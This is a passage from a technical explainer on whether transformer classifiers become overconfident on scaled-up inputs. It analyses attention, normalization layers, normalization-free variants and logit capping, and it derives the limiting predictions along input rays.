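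A small example has two positions with scores 0.5 and 0.4 and values 1 and −1.

| α | Weight on the first position | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.711 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 100 |

The output grows 200-fold between α = 1 and α = 10 because the two values nearly cancel at first, and this cancellation disappears as attention concentrates on one of them. After that, the output grows linearly with α.

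The choice of winning position plays the same role as the on-off pattern of units in a ReLU network. There are finitely many positions, and for each choice of winners attention copies a fixed linear function of the input. The scores are quadratic, so the boundaries between these choices are curved and the convexity step in Lemma 3.1 does not apply. But the winners still stop changing far enough along a ray. With position vectors added back, the difference between two scores is a quadratic polynomial in α, which changes sign at most twice unless it is zero everywhere. If two positions tie exactly, as identical ones do, attention splits between them and the output is α times the average of their values.

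Attention therefore doesn't change the degree of growth. If the residual stream grows like α⁴ after two SwiGLU layers, the attention scores grow like α⁸, so the attention weights converge even sooner, and the values still grow like α⁴.

### Attention when one token grows

Suppose instead that a single token grows and the rest of the sequence stays the same, as when one sensor reading in a series runs off the scale. Naim and colleagues work out this case exactly, in their Lemma 5, for one attention layer whose tokens are single numbers. The layer has no normalization, biases or position vectors, and the token x that grows attends to itself and to p fixed context tokens x₁, …, xₚ. As x goes to plus or minus infinity, the output at its position is

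x · A + B + a vanishing term

The vector A depends only on the weights and on p. The values of the context tokens enter only through B, which stays bounded and can differ between the two directions.

The proof rests on one number per head. Because tokens are single numbers, the score between tokens s and t is c·s·t, where c is the head's query-key product, a constant that the weights determine. The growing token's score with itself is cx², and its score with a context token is only cx·xⱼ. The sign of c decides the outcome:

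- If c is positive, the token's score with itself outruns all the others. Attention concentrates on the growing token, and the head's output grows like x.
- If c is negative, the score with itself falls fastest and its weight vanishes. Attention moves to the context token that lies furthest in the opposite direction, and the output stays bounded.
- If c is zero, all the weights equal 1/(p + 1), and the output grows like x/(p + 1).

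Take the context tokens −1, 0.5 and 2. Before the head's output matrices act, the weighted average is:

| x | c = 1 | c = 0 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.88 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.4 | −1.00 |

A head with a negative c stops the growth of its own output, because its attention weight on the growing token goes to zero. If every head in the layer had a negative c, A would be zero and the whole attention output would stay bounded. With eight heads and random weights, this happens in about one layer out of 256. But Lemma 5 describes attention without its skip connection. In a transformer, the skip connection adds the growing token's own embedding to the attention output, so the sum stays bounded only if A exactly cancels that embedding.

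Real tokens are vectors. A token's score with itself is α² q·k / √m, where q and k are its query and key at α = 1. The sign of q·k depends on the token's direction as well as on the head.

The same two outcomes are possible at other positions that attend to the growing token, but they develop more slowly. The queries at those positions don't grow, so their scores with the growing token grow only like α. If such a score is positive, the growing token eventually receives nearly all of that position's attention and passes on a value that grows like α. If it is negative, the position's attention weight on the token shrinks toward zero.

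Naim and colleagues use the lemma to help explain why small transformers fail at regression when a query lies far outside the training range. They also measured this concentration of attention in trained models. A is the important part for confidence. When a classifier reads its logits from this layer without normalization, the gaps between the logits grow linearly with x, and far enough out the context tokens no longer affect which class gets the highest logit.

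### Normalized queries and keys

Some transformers, such as Qwen3, normalize each query and key before taking their product. If we ignore biases and the small constant ε, multiplying the whole sequence by α doesn't change the scores or attention weights, because normalization cancels α in every query and key. Attention therefore no longer settles on one position as α grows. The values are not normalized, so they are still multiplied by α, and so is the output.

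When only one token grows, normalizing queries and keys removes the one exception to growth that Lemma 5 allows. With learned gains of 1, every query and key has length √m, so all scores lie between −√m and √m, or between −8 and 8 for m = 64. Because the scores are bounded, the growing token's softmax weight no longer shrinks toward zero as the token grows, however low its score. That weight multiplies a value that grows without bound, so the head's output grows linearly unless its value matrix maps the token to zero. The growth may be very slow, since the smallest possible weight is about 10⁻¹⁰ with 1,000 positions and m = 64.

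### All three together

Without normalization, a transformer's logits grow linearly along almost every ray if it uses GELU, and much faster if it uses SwiGLU. Theorem 3.1 does not cover these transformers because they are not piecewise affine, but its conclusion still holds, provided that no tie for the fastest-growing logit persists. None of GELU, SwiGLU or softmax attention stops the growth, because the residual stream keeps growing and the readout only multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits. Real transformers apply a final normalization before the readout, and Naim and colleagues prove that this keeps the readout's input within a fixed range.

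## Does normalization stop the logits from growing?

Normalization stops the logits from growing without limit if it comes just before the readout. There it limits the length of the vector r from which the model computes its logits. For fixed weights, this bounds every logit gap and therefore the model's confidence, but the bound is usually far too high to prevent overconfident predictions. Normalization elsewhere gives no such bound if a skip connection carries the growing input around it.

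### The bound on the readout

Naim and colleagues bound the output of LayerNorm in their Lemma 1. Take any vector v with d entries, whose mean is μ and whose variance is σ². Before the gain and shift, LayerNorm turns it into u = (v − μ) / √(σ² + ε). The squared length of u is

‖u‖² = Σᵢ (vᵢ − μ)² / (σ² + ε) = dσ² / (σ² + ε) ≤ d

so u is never longer than √d. Multiplying by the gain γ stretches u by at most the largest |γᵢ|, and adding the shift β adds at most ‖β‖ to the length. The readout therefore receives a vector r with

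‖r‖ ≤ R, where R = max|γᵢ| · √d + ‖β‖

For RMSNorm, the same argument gives R = max|γᵢ| · √d. R does not depend on the vector v, so the bound holds however large the norm of the residual stream becomes.

Theorem 2 of the same paper adds that any continuous function of r is bounded too, because r stays in a closed and bounded set. This covers readouts that contain a small MLP. For a linear readout the bound is explicit. The gap between classes k and l is (wₖ − wₗ)·r, and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths:

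|zₖ − zₗ| ≤ R ‖wₖ − wₗ‖

A bias in the readout adds the fixed difference between the two classes' biases. Without one, putting the largest possible gaps into the softmax gives the ceiling on the confidence in class k:

pₖ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−R ‖wₖ − wₗ‖))

with one term in the sum for each other class l.

In a ReLU network, confidence comes arbitrarily close to 1 as the input grows. With a final normalization, the readout is no longer unbounded, so the fourth property in the proof by Hein and colleagues fails. The theorem's conclusion fails too, because confidence on any input stays at or below a fixed number less than 1 and so cannot tend to 1 along any ray.

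The same bound limits transformers in regression. Naim and colleagues deduce that a transformer with a final normalization can't fit any non-constant polynomial over its whole domain, because the polynomial eventually leaves the range of values the transformer can predict.

### How high the ceiling is

The base Vision Transformer has a width of 768. If its final normalization has a gain of 1 and no shift, then R = √768 ≈ 27.7. If two classes also have readout rows 0.5 apart, the gap between their logits can reach 13.9, and the ceiling on two-class confidence is 0.999999. The table gives the ceiling for other distances between rows, and for a width of 2,880, the width of the larger gpt-oss model.

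| Distance between the two rows | Ceiling at width 768 | Ceiling at width 2,880 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 1 minus about 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 1 minus about 10⁻¹² | 1 minus about 10⁻²⁴ |

At width 768, two-class confidence would stay below 0.9 only if the rows were within 0.08 of each other. The maximum logit gap grows with the square root of the width, so wider models can reach higher confidence unless their rows are closer together.

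With many classes, the formula overstates the highest confidence the model can reach, because a single r can't point along all the differences between rows at once. Suppose there are 100 classes whose rows are all 0.5 apart, again at width 768 and with RMSNorm. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.9999. The best possible r points from the average of the other 99 rows towards the winning class's row. The winning logit then exceeds each of the other logits by 9.85, which gives a confidence of 0.995, still close to certainty.

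A ceiling low enough to prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs would also limit the model's confidence on its training examples, because it applies to every input. If a classifier labels a clear photograph of a dog with 99.9% confidence, its ceiling is at least 99.9%, and the bound doesn't prevent it from labeling noise with the same confidence.

Training also changes the bound. Doubling the gain and the shift doubles R, and doubling all the readout rows doubles the distances between them. Each finished model therefore has its own bound, and no single bound covers every model that training could produce.

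### Normalization inside the network

Pre-norm transformers also normalize the input of every sublayer. Naim and colleagues point out that this does not bound the residual stream, which at position i still ends as

E xᵢ + pᵢ + (the sum of all the sublayer outputs)

The sublayer outputs can't grow without limit. Each sublayer reads normalized vectors, whose length is bounded. Attention averages value vectors computed from them, and the MLP is a continuous function of one of them, so the weights set a maximum length for every output. Call the total of these maxima S. If the input is multiplied by α and the model has no final normalization, the gap between two classes is

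α (wₖ − wₗ)·E xᵢ + a remainder of at most ‖wₖ − wₗ‖ (‖pᵢ‖ + S)

The first part grows linearly with α, and the remainder does not grow. If (wₖ − wₗ)·E xᵢ is 0.5 and the remainder is at most 20 in absolute value, the gap at α = 100 is between 30 and 70. When α is large enough, the embedding and the readout determine the class as a linear classifier would, and confidence tends to 1 unless the logits of two classes tie for the fastest growth.

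Internal normalization prevents the compounding growth that SwiGLU causes in an unnormalized stack. When every sublayer receives a normalized vector, SwiGLU can't amplify the growing stream, and only the linear growth of the embedding remains.

Even that growth may not reach the logits, depending on which position the model computes them from. The Vision Transformer uses the class token, whose initial vector doesn't depend on the image. Image information reaches that position only through attention, which takes normalized vectors as input, so the final vector's length is at most that of the initial vector plus S. A pre-norm Vision Transformer that uses its class token therefore has bounded logits even without a final normalization, although S may be large. If the model instead averaged the final vectors of the patches, skip connections would carry the growing embeddings to the readout, and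 the model would need the final normalization to keep the logits bounded.

Normalizing directly after the embedding, before the first skip connection branches off, would also stop the logits from growing without bound. The residual stream would then start from vectors of bounded length, and only bounded vectors would be added to it.

### One layer norm in a fully connected network

A pre-norm transformer without a final normalization can have unbounded logits even though it contains dozens of layer norms. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, by Ziomek and colleagues, does not contradict this despite its title, because its main theorems concern fully connected networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. A LayerNorm anywhere in such a network bounds the input to everything after it. If the later layers are treated as the readout, the argument behind Naim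 and colleagues' Theorem 2 already shows that the output is bounded for fixed weights.

Ziomek and colleagues prove something about training as well. They study infinitely wide networks that gradient descent trains to convergence on squared error. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. In the proof of Theorem 3.1, the training set that makes the average prediction unbounded without LayerNorm has inputs that all point less than 90 degrees away from each other, and at least one label that is not zero. The condition on the angles is easy to meet. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so any two images that are bright in the same place satisfy it.

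Theorem 3.2 states that with at least one LayerNorm, Θ(x, x), the squared length of the gradient at x, never exceeds some constant C. A small change in a first-layer weight changes that layer's output in proportion to the input, so without LayerNorm the gradient grows with the input. A LayerNorm directly after the first linear layer divides that change by the size of the layer's output, which grows at the same rate, so the growth cancels. Later layers receive only vectors of fixed length, so their gradients don't grow either. If the LayerNorm comes deeper in the network, the change and the divisor still grow with the same power of the input. That power is 1 at every depth for ReLU and rises with depth for squared ReLU.

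From this, Theorem 3.3 bounds the trained network's prediction for every x, however far x is from the training data. The extended versions in the paper's appendix allow activations that are only asymptotically homogeneous, with degree above 0.5. GELU and SiLU qualify because they have degree 1.

Another extension reaches beyond fully connected networks. It covers any architecture built from a broad set of standard operations, including attention, if the network starts with a linear layer followed directly by LayerNorm. In that case the kernel depends on the two inputs only through

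(x·x′/n + s²) / √((‖x‖²/n + s²)(‖x′‖²/n + s²))

where n is the number of input values and s sets the size of the initial biases. This is a cosine similarity with a small correction, so it lies between −1 and 1 for all inputs. A standard pre-norm transformer does not have this form, because its first skip connection leaves the stream before the first normalization. A transformer with a LayerNorm directly after the embedding comes much closer.

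These theorems don't transfer easily to a trained classifier. Theorem 3.3 bounds the average prediction over random initial weights, and a single network can deviate from that average. Classifiers also usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. On data the network classifies perfectly, this loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so there is no finite minimum for training to converge to.

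### Checking the printed bound

For N training points, Theorem 3.3 gives the bound

√(C · max|y| / λ_min) · N

Here max|y| is the largest absolute label, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix K that contains Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of training points. This formula can't be right in general. The average prediction at x is

k(x)·K⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training point, and y lists the labels. The formula is linear in y, so multiplying every label by 4 multiplies every prediction by 4. The printed bound only doubles.

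A single training point gives a counterexample. If its label is 4 and the kernel satisfies Θ(x, x) = C for every x, as it does when the network starts with a linear layer and a LayerNorm, then N = 1, λ_min = C, and the printed bound is √4 = 2. But the trained network predicts 4 at the training point.

To derive a correct bound, write the kernel as a dot product of feature vectors, Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). The prediction then equals ψ(x)·q for a vector q that training determines, with

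‖q‖² = y·K⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖² / λ_min ≤ N (max|y|)² / λ_min

Theorem 3.2 gives ‖ψ(x)‖ ≤ √C. Multiplying the two lengths yields

|average prediction| ≤ max|y| · √(C·N / λ_min)

This bound is proportional to the labels, as it should be. In the counterexample it gives exactly 4.

The published proof has an extra square root in three places. It bounds ‖y‖ by √(N max|y|) instead of √N · max|y|, the length of k(x) by √(N·C) instead of √N · C, and the factor by which K⁻¹ can stretch a vector by 1/√λ_min instead of 1/λ_min. Correcting only these steps gives the bound max|y| · C·N/λ_min, which is valid but looser than the form above.

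The errors do not affect the paper's conclusion that the prediction is bounded. The printed formula still holds whenever no label exceeds N in absolute value, because it is then at least as large as the correct bound. This is true of the paper's age-prediction task, where the dataset has over 20,000 images and the oldest person is 116. The preprint by Ziomek and colleagues has only one version, dated 20 May 2025, so no later preprint corrects the formula. Anyone citing the formula from the NeurIPS 2025 version should check it against the form derived here.

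Even the correct bound is loose. The eigenvalues of K add up to at most N·C, so the smallest is at most C, and the bound is at least √N times the largest label. With 10,000 training examples and labels between −1 and 1, the bound allows predictions of 100 or more. If the output were a logit gap, a value that large would mean near-certainty.

### Weights that hide the normalization

Proposition 3.4 in the same paper shows why Ziomek and colleagues need a theory of training. No single bound covers all the weights that minimise the training loss, including those that gradient descent doesn't find. Each choice of weights could still have its own bound.

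A network with one input shows how this happens. The first layer computes four numbers from x and a small positive constant δ:

(1/δ, x, −x, −1/δ)

Their mean is 0 and their variance is (1/δ² + x²)/2. If |x| is much smaller than 1/δ, the two constants dominate the variance, and LayerNorm divides by nearly the same number for every input. The next layer can undo that division by multiplying the second entry by √(1 + δ²) / (√2·δ). Ignoring LayerNorm's own ε, the output is

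f(x) = √(1 + δ²) · x / √(1 + δ²x²)

Suppose the training set has one example, with input 1 and label 1. The network fits it exactly for every δ, but its predictions on other inputs vary widely with δ.

| δ | f(1) | f(10) | f(1,000) | Upper limit of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 10.05 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10.0 | 707 | 1,000 |

Every row has an upper limit, but a small enough δ makes that limit as high as we like. With δ = 0.001, the network is almost linear up to an input of about 100, as if it had no LayerNorm. The example adapts a construction by Ziomek and colleagues, which inserts a similar block into a larger network. Their construction reproduces the original network's outputs only approximately, while the network here fits its training example exactly.

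A transformer could make its final normalization have little effect in the same way. If biases or position vectors put a large constant into entries of the residual stream that the readout ignores, the normalization divides by nearly the same number until the input outgrows the constant. Over that range, the logit gaps can grow linearly along a ray, as in a ReLU network. Large readout weights would compensate for the division, but they would also raise the bound on the logit gaps. The bound alone therefore can't show that a transformer behaves differently from a ReLU network at the input sizes that occur in practice, because that depends on the trained weights.

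### Transformers without normalization layers

Some designs replace normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately. Zhu (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(v) = γ ⊙ tanh(a v) + β

where training sets the number a along with the gain and shift. Its 2026 successor, Dynamic erf or Derf, comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues, in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*:

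Derf(v) = γ ⊙ erf(a v + s) + β

The error function erf is an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and s is a learned shift. Both curves stay between −1 and 1, so a vector of d such entries has length at most √d. The bound R for LayerNorm therefore also holds for DyT and Derf. If either layer comes just before the readout, the logits stay bounded.

The ceiling can be much lower than with LayerNorm. With a gain of 1 and no shift, the gap is at most the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two rows. Suppose again that the width is 768 and the rows are 0.5 apart. If the difference is spread evenly over the entries, the gap can reach 13.9, as before. If the rows differ in just one entry, the gap can't exceed 0.5, because tanh keeps that entry of r within 1. LayerNorm would let the same entry reach almost 27.7 by shrinking the others.

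Chen and colleagues also tested whether the function that replaces normalization has to be bounded. They trained base-size Vision Transformers on ImageNet, replacing every normalization layer with the same type of function.

| Replacement for normalization | ImageNet accuracy | Is the function bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| None (LayerNorm) | 82.3% | Yes |
| DyT | 82.5% | Yes |
| Derf | 82.8% | Yes |
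| 99% erf(t) + 1% t | 82.4% | No, grows linearly |
| arcsinh(t) | 82.2% | No, grows logarithmically |
| sign(t) · ln(t² + 1) | 82.1% | No, grows logarithmically |
| sign(t) · \|t\|^(2/3) | Training failed | No, grows like a power of t |
| t | Training failed | No, grows linearly |

Clipping arcsinh to a finite range improved accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so boundedness helps a little, but training doesn't require it. Training fails when growth is fast across the whole network, which Chen and colleagues attribute to large gradients at the start of training.

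The unbounded functions that do train would remove the ceiling. Suppose that arcsinh comes just before the readout and that the residual stream there grows in proportion to α. Each entry then grows like ln α, and so does a typical gap. If the gap between two classes equals ln α, the confidence is

1 / (1 + 1/α)

which is 0.91 at α = 10 and 0.999 at α = 1,000. Confidence still tends to 1, as in the ReLU theorem, only much more slowly. With a gap of α itself, it would already be 0.99995 at α = 10. The mixture of 99% erf and 1% t brings back linear growth, with a small slope. Both functions cost almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs, so test accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model has a ceiling.

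Researchers can also remove normalization from a model after training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) scales this up to GPT-2 XL. If a model loses its final normalization and nothing else bounds the readout's input, the ceiling on the logits derived above no longer applies, regardless of how accurate the model is on ordinary inputs.

### Capping the logits

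Logit capping bounds the scores themselves. A common form replaces each logit z with

c · tanh(z / c)

for a fixed positive number c. Logits much smaller than c barely change, and no logit can leave the range from −c to c. Every gap is then below 2c, whatever the rest of the network does, and with K classes the confidence stays below 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−2c)). With two classes and c = 30, this ceiling is 1 minus about 10⁻²⁶.

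Capping can also bring the logits closer together. The two-class ReLU network from the proof has logits of 0.9α − 0.3 and 0.3α − 0.1 once α exceeds 2. The table shows how capping changes them when c = 30.

| α | Gap without the cap | Gap with the cap | Confidence with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 599.8 | about 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |

Both logits are positive and growing, so both eventually reach the cap, and the gap between them closes. Far out, the network is completely unsure, as a user would want, but at α = 100 it is still 99.9% confident. If one logit rose while the other fell, they would settle at c and −c, and the confidence would reach its ceiling instead.

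In a transformer with a final normalization, the logits are already bounded, but training can raise that bound because the gain and the readout rows are learned. The cap adds a limit, c, that training can't change. Keeping two-class confidence below 0.9 would require a c of about 1.1, and the model could then never assign more than 90% probability to either class, even on the clearest examples in its training set.

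## Where do a transformer's predictions go as its input is scaled up?

A final normalization keeps confidence below a fixed ceiling, but confidence could still oscillate, fall to an even split between the classes, or settle just under the ceiling. In a transformer with continuous inputs, such as image patches or sensor readings, confidence normally settles at a fixed value along each ray as the input is scaled up. That value depends on which position the model reads its logits from. Naim and colleagues point out that their bound does not prove convergence to particular limits. The limits here are derived from the equations of the forward pass, not from a published theorem.

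### Reading from a position that grows

Take a pre-norm model that reads its logits from position i, and multiply the whole input by α. The residual stream at that position ends as

h(α) = α E xᵢ + s(α)

where s(α) is the sum of the position vector, any bias in the embedding, and the outputs of all the attention and MLP sublayers. Every sublayer receives a normalized input, so the length of s(α) never exceeds some constant B. Dividing by α gives

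h(α)/α = E xᵢ + s(α)/α

and the last term shrinks to zero. If we ignore ε, RMSNorm returns the same vector for h(α) as for h(α)/α. The readout's input therefore converges:

r(α) → γ ⊙ √d · E xᵢ / ‖E xᵢ‖

For LayerNorm, subtract the mean from the entries of E xᵢ first and add the shift β at the end.

In this limit, the model predicts as it would without its attention and MLP sublayers or the position vector, using only the embedding, the final normalization and the readout. A ReLU network becomes affine far out, with a matrix V that depends on the region where the ray ends, whereas the transformer's limit uses the same matrices for every ray.

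The sublayers' influence shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The sine of the angle between h(α) and E xᵢ is at most B / (α‖E xᵢ‖). If B is 20 times the length of E xᵢ, the two vectors are less than 6 degrees apart at α = 200 and less than 0.6 degrees apart at α = 2,000.

The derivation requires only that the sublayer outputs be bounded. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a growth exponent, which means that the component's output grows no faster than the input's size raised to that power. The exponent is 0 for any sublayer with a normalized input, so the choice between GELU and SwiGLU doesn't affect the limit. Using a mixture of experts doesn't affect it either, because the output stays bounded even though it jumps when the routing changes.

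### A worked example

For example, suppose a stream has two entries and equals α(3, 4) + (5, 0), where α(3, 4) is the growing embedding and (5, 0) stands for everything the model adds to it. In a real transformer, the added part would change somewhat with α. The model applies RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and no ε, and its readout rows are (2, 0) for class 1 and (0, 2) for class 2.

At α = 1 the stream is (8, 4), its root mean square is √40 ≈ 6.32, and the normalized vector is (1.26, 0.63). The logits are 2.53 and 1.26, so class 1 gets a probability of 0.78. The table shows how the results change as α increases along the ray. It also includes two variants, one with a readout ten times larger and one without normalization.

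| α | Stream | Normalized vector | Prediction | With a readout ten times larger | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 4) | (1.26, 0.63) | Class 1, 0.78 | Class 1, 0.999997 | Class 1, 0.9997 |
| 5 | (20, 20) | (1, 1) | Tie, 0.5 | Tie, 0.5 | Tie, 0.5 |
| 10 | (35, 40) | (0.93, 1.06) | Class 2, 0.57 | Class 2, 0.93 | Class 2, 0.99995 |
| 100 | (305, 400) | (0.86, 1.12) | Class 2, 0.63 | Class 2, 0.995 | Class 2, 1 minus about 10⁻⁸³ |
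| Limit | direction of (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | Class 2, 0.64 | Class 2, 0.9965 | Class 2, tends to 1 |

The three models predict the same class at every α, because dividing both entries by the same positive number can't change which logit is larger. As α increases, the gap between the logits grows without limit in the model without normalization, but levels off at 0.57 with normalization, or at 5.7 with normalization and the larger readout.

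A model can still be confident when the gap is bounded. The low limit of 0.64 depends on the direction of the ray and on the size of the readout, which is learned by fitting the training data. If we pick the direction of the embedding at random, the original model ends above 90% confidence for 63% of directions. With the larger readout, the share is 96.5%. Nothing in the architecture makes a low limit more likely for directions that the training data never contained.

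### The size of the input disappears

In the example, confidence in class 2 is 0.637 at α = 1,000 and 0.638 at α = 1,000,000. The second input is a thousand times farther out, but the readout receives practically the same vector. The final normalization makes very distant inputs on one ray nearly indistinguishable, so any score computed from r alone, including confidence, is a poor measure of how far out they are.

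Ba and colleagues listed this insensitivity as a property of LayerNorm. Rescaling a single training case leaves a layer-normalized network's prediction unchanged, unlike in batch normalization, an older method that computes its statistics over many examples. In a transformer this holds only in the limit of large inputs, because the position vectors don't scale with the input. Even in a model without position vectors, the first sublayer adds a vector that doesn't grow with the input, so the residual stream is no longer an exact multiple of its value before scaling.

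McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the forward computation of a pre-norm model depends far more on a vector's direction than on its size. But the gradient passing back through a normalization shrinks in proportion to 1 over the vector's root mean square. A fixed change to the input therefore moves the logits less and less as the input goes far out along a ray. A change that grows with α still matters, because it moves the input onto a different ray.

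### Reading from a class token

The standard Vision Transformer reads its logits from the class token, where the stream stays bounded, so the sublayers' contributions are not drowned out.

The patches' streams do grow with α. At each patch j, the embedding α E xⱼ eventually outweighs everything else, so the normalized patch converges to the direction of E xⱼ at every layer. In the limit, the class token attends to the same patch directions in layer 12 as in layer 1. Whatever earlier layers added to the patches becomes negligible, so the patches can no longer exchange information with one another. The sublayers at the class token's position still operate normally. The logits converge to the output of this reduced computation, which has no simple formula.

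The position vectors also become negligible as the input is scaled up. If a model encodes position only by adding a vector to each patch, shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the prediction the model approaches or its confidence. A model with rotary embeddings would keep position information, because they are applied after normalization.

In principle, a class-token model could learn to recognise a huge input. The position vector makes up a noticeable part of each normalized patch at moderate scales, but almost none of it at large scales. An attention head could detect this difference and add a signal to the class token that lowers the logit gaps. Because the class token's stream stays bounded, the signal would still reach the readout. However, ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and the signal would be nearly the same at α = 10,000 and α = 1,000,000 because the position vector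 is practically gone in both cases.

### Averaging over patches

Some image models average the final patch vectors instead of using a class token. Here, the order of the last two steps matters.

If the model averages first and normalizes afterwards, the average grows like α times the embedding of the mean patch, and the limit is the direction of that embedding. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the limiting prediction therefore depends only on a single averaged tile of that size, however many patches the image has.

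If the model normalizes each patch first and then averages, the limit is the average of the patch directions, with faint patches counting as much as bright ones. When the directions disagree, they partly cancel, which shortens r and narrows the logit gaps. If 196 patches pointed in unrelated directions, the average would be about 14 times shorter than if they were identical. This would make the model less confident on some strange images. But pixel values are never negative, so even noise patches share a brightness component, and their directions are unlikely to be fully unrelated.

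### Post-norm models

In a post-norm model, the first attention sublayer receives vectors that really do grow, so each of its heads normally settles on one position and copies a value that grows like α. With a single head that settles on position j, the stream at position i approaches

α (E xᵢ + M E xⱼ)

where M is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The normalization that follows turns this sum into a vector gᵢ that no longer depends on α.

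From then on, the activations do not grow. The rest of the network processes g₁, …, gₙ like any other sequence of normalized vectors, and its sublayers keep their full influence. The logits converge to the trained network's output for that sequence. A deep post-norm model can therefore apply a complicated function to the direction of a very distant input, whereas a pre-norm model that reads from a growing position applies only a linear readout. Neither design gives a reason to expect low confidence.

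A pre-norm model that normalizes directly after its embedding behaves much like the post-norm one. Its residual stream starts from a vector that converges as α grows, so every later sublayer still affects the prediction.

### When only some tokens grow

If one token's embedding grows while the others stay fixed, and a pre-norm model reads its output from that token's position, the limit is again set by the direction of that embedding. The other tokens contribute only to the bounded part of the residual stream, so the limit doesn't depend on them.

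This case matches an observation by Naim and colleagues. Their regression models receive a list of examples followed by a query number, and as the query grows in magnitude, the predictions settle at two fixed values, whatever the examples are. The embedding multiplies the query x by a vector w. The stream's direction tends to w as x goes to plus infinity and to −w as x goes to minus infinity. With LayerNorm and a linear readout, the two limiting predictions lie equally far above and below a constant that LayerNorm's shift and the readout bias determine.

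Naim and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to attention, using their lemma about a layer without normalization. In a pre-norm model, the skip connection is enough to explain the convergence, because it carries the embedding forward unchanged while normalization stops the attention output from growing.

If the model predicts from a position other than the scaled-up token's, that token acts as a fixed vector in every layer. Its attention scores level off because normalized queries and keys have bounded length. Other positions can still attend to the token, but they receive only its original direction, without anything earlier layers added. The prediction converges to a limit that still depends on the context.

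### Exceptions to the limit

The limit requires E xᵢ to be nonzero after centring. If all entries of E xᵢ are identical, every LayerNorm in the model removes it, and the token has the same effect as a blank one at every α. With RMSNorm, which doesn't centre its input, this happens only if E xᵢ is exactly zero.

Such inputs always exist in the base Vision Transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch has 768 values (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours) and the stream has 768 entries, but centring removes one dimension, so at least one patch pattern must disappear. The patterns that disappear normally form a set of zero volume, so this exception is about as rare as a tie in the ReLU theorem. Patterns that nearly disappear are more likely, and they still reach the limit, but at a larger α.

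Biases can matter more in the limit for a transformer than for a ReLU network, where the gaps between logits grow until the biases are negligible. In a transformer, only the constants added before the final normalization become negligible. The shift β and any readout bias are added afterwards and still affect the logits, which stay bounded. If class 1 in the worked example has a readout bias of 1, its logit at the limit rises from 1.70 to 2.70, above class 2's 2.26, and the model predicts class 1 with a probability of 0.61.

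The constant ε has almost no effect far along a ray because it is added to a mean square that grows like α². Gu and colleagues point out that without ε, the normalization's sensitivity to small input changes is unbounded near zero.

Some models normalize their input before the first layer, which removes its scale. PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting time series, does this to each series, so multiplying a whole series by α doesn't change what the first layer receives. Training can also make a model less sensitive to scale than its architecture alone makes it.

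### How far out the limit begins

An image file can't store arbitrarily large pixel values, so it matters how far the input must be scaled up before the embedding dominates s(α). That depends on the length of s(α) compared with that of the embedding, and in a pre-norm model the length of s(α) tends to increase with depth.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why the residual stream grows with depth. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so the stream's length is about √L. To have a real effect, a later layer must add a vector of similar length, which makes the stream even longer.

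Twelve layers contain 24 sublayers. If each adds an independent vector as long as the embedding, their sum is about 4.9 times as long as the embedding. If each instead adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and as long as the stream is at that point, the stream ends up 4,096 times as long as the embedding. To bring the stream within 6 degrees of the embedding's direction, α must be about 50 in the first case and about 40,000 in the second. A model could therefore be very far from its limit at ordinary brightness.

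*ResiDual* (2023) describes a similar dilution inside ordinary pre-norm models. If the sublayer outputs are independent random vectors of equal typical size, the k-th output changes the normalized state by an amount proportional to 1/√k. The residual stream's norm grows as outputs are added, so each new output changes its direction less, just as all the outputs together change the direction of an embedding less when it is scaled up hugely.

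Normalizing each sublayer's output as well as its input limits this growth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that, in such a model, the average absolute size of the final entries is at most a term set by the input plus an amount proportional to depth. If the embedding stays the same and the layers add less to it, the limit begins at a smaller α. A change that makes training more stable can therefore lower the α at which the embedding outweighs everything the layers have computed.

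*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses this arrangement and also divides the stream by the square root of the number of accumulated sublayers. The division keeps the stream's values small but doesn't change the limit, because it shrinks the embedding and the additions by the same factor and so doesn't change the stream's direction.

### Large vectors in language models

Text tokens can't be multiplied by α, but in many language models a few entries of the residual stream become very large at particular tokens. McClendon and colleagues cite a common definition of these "massive activations", which requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

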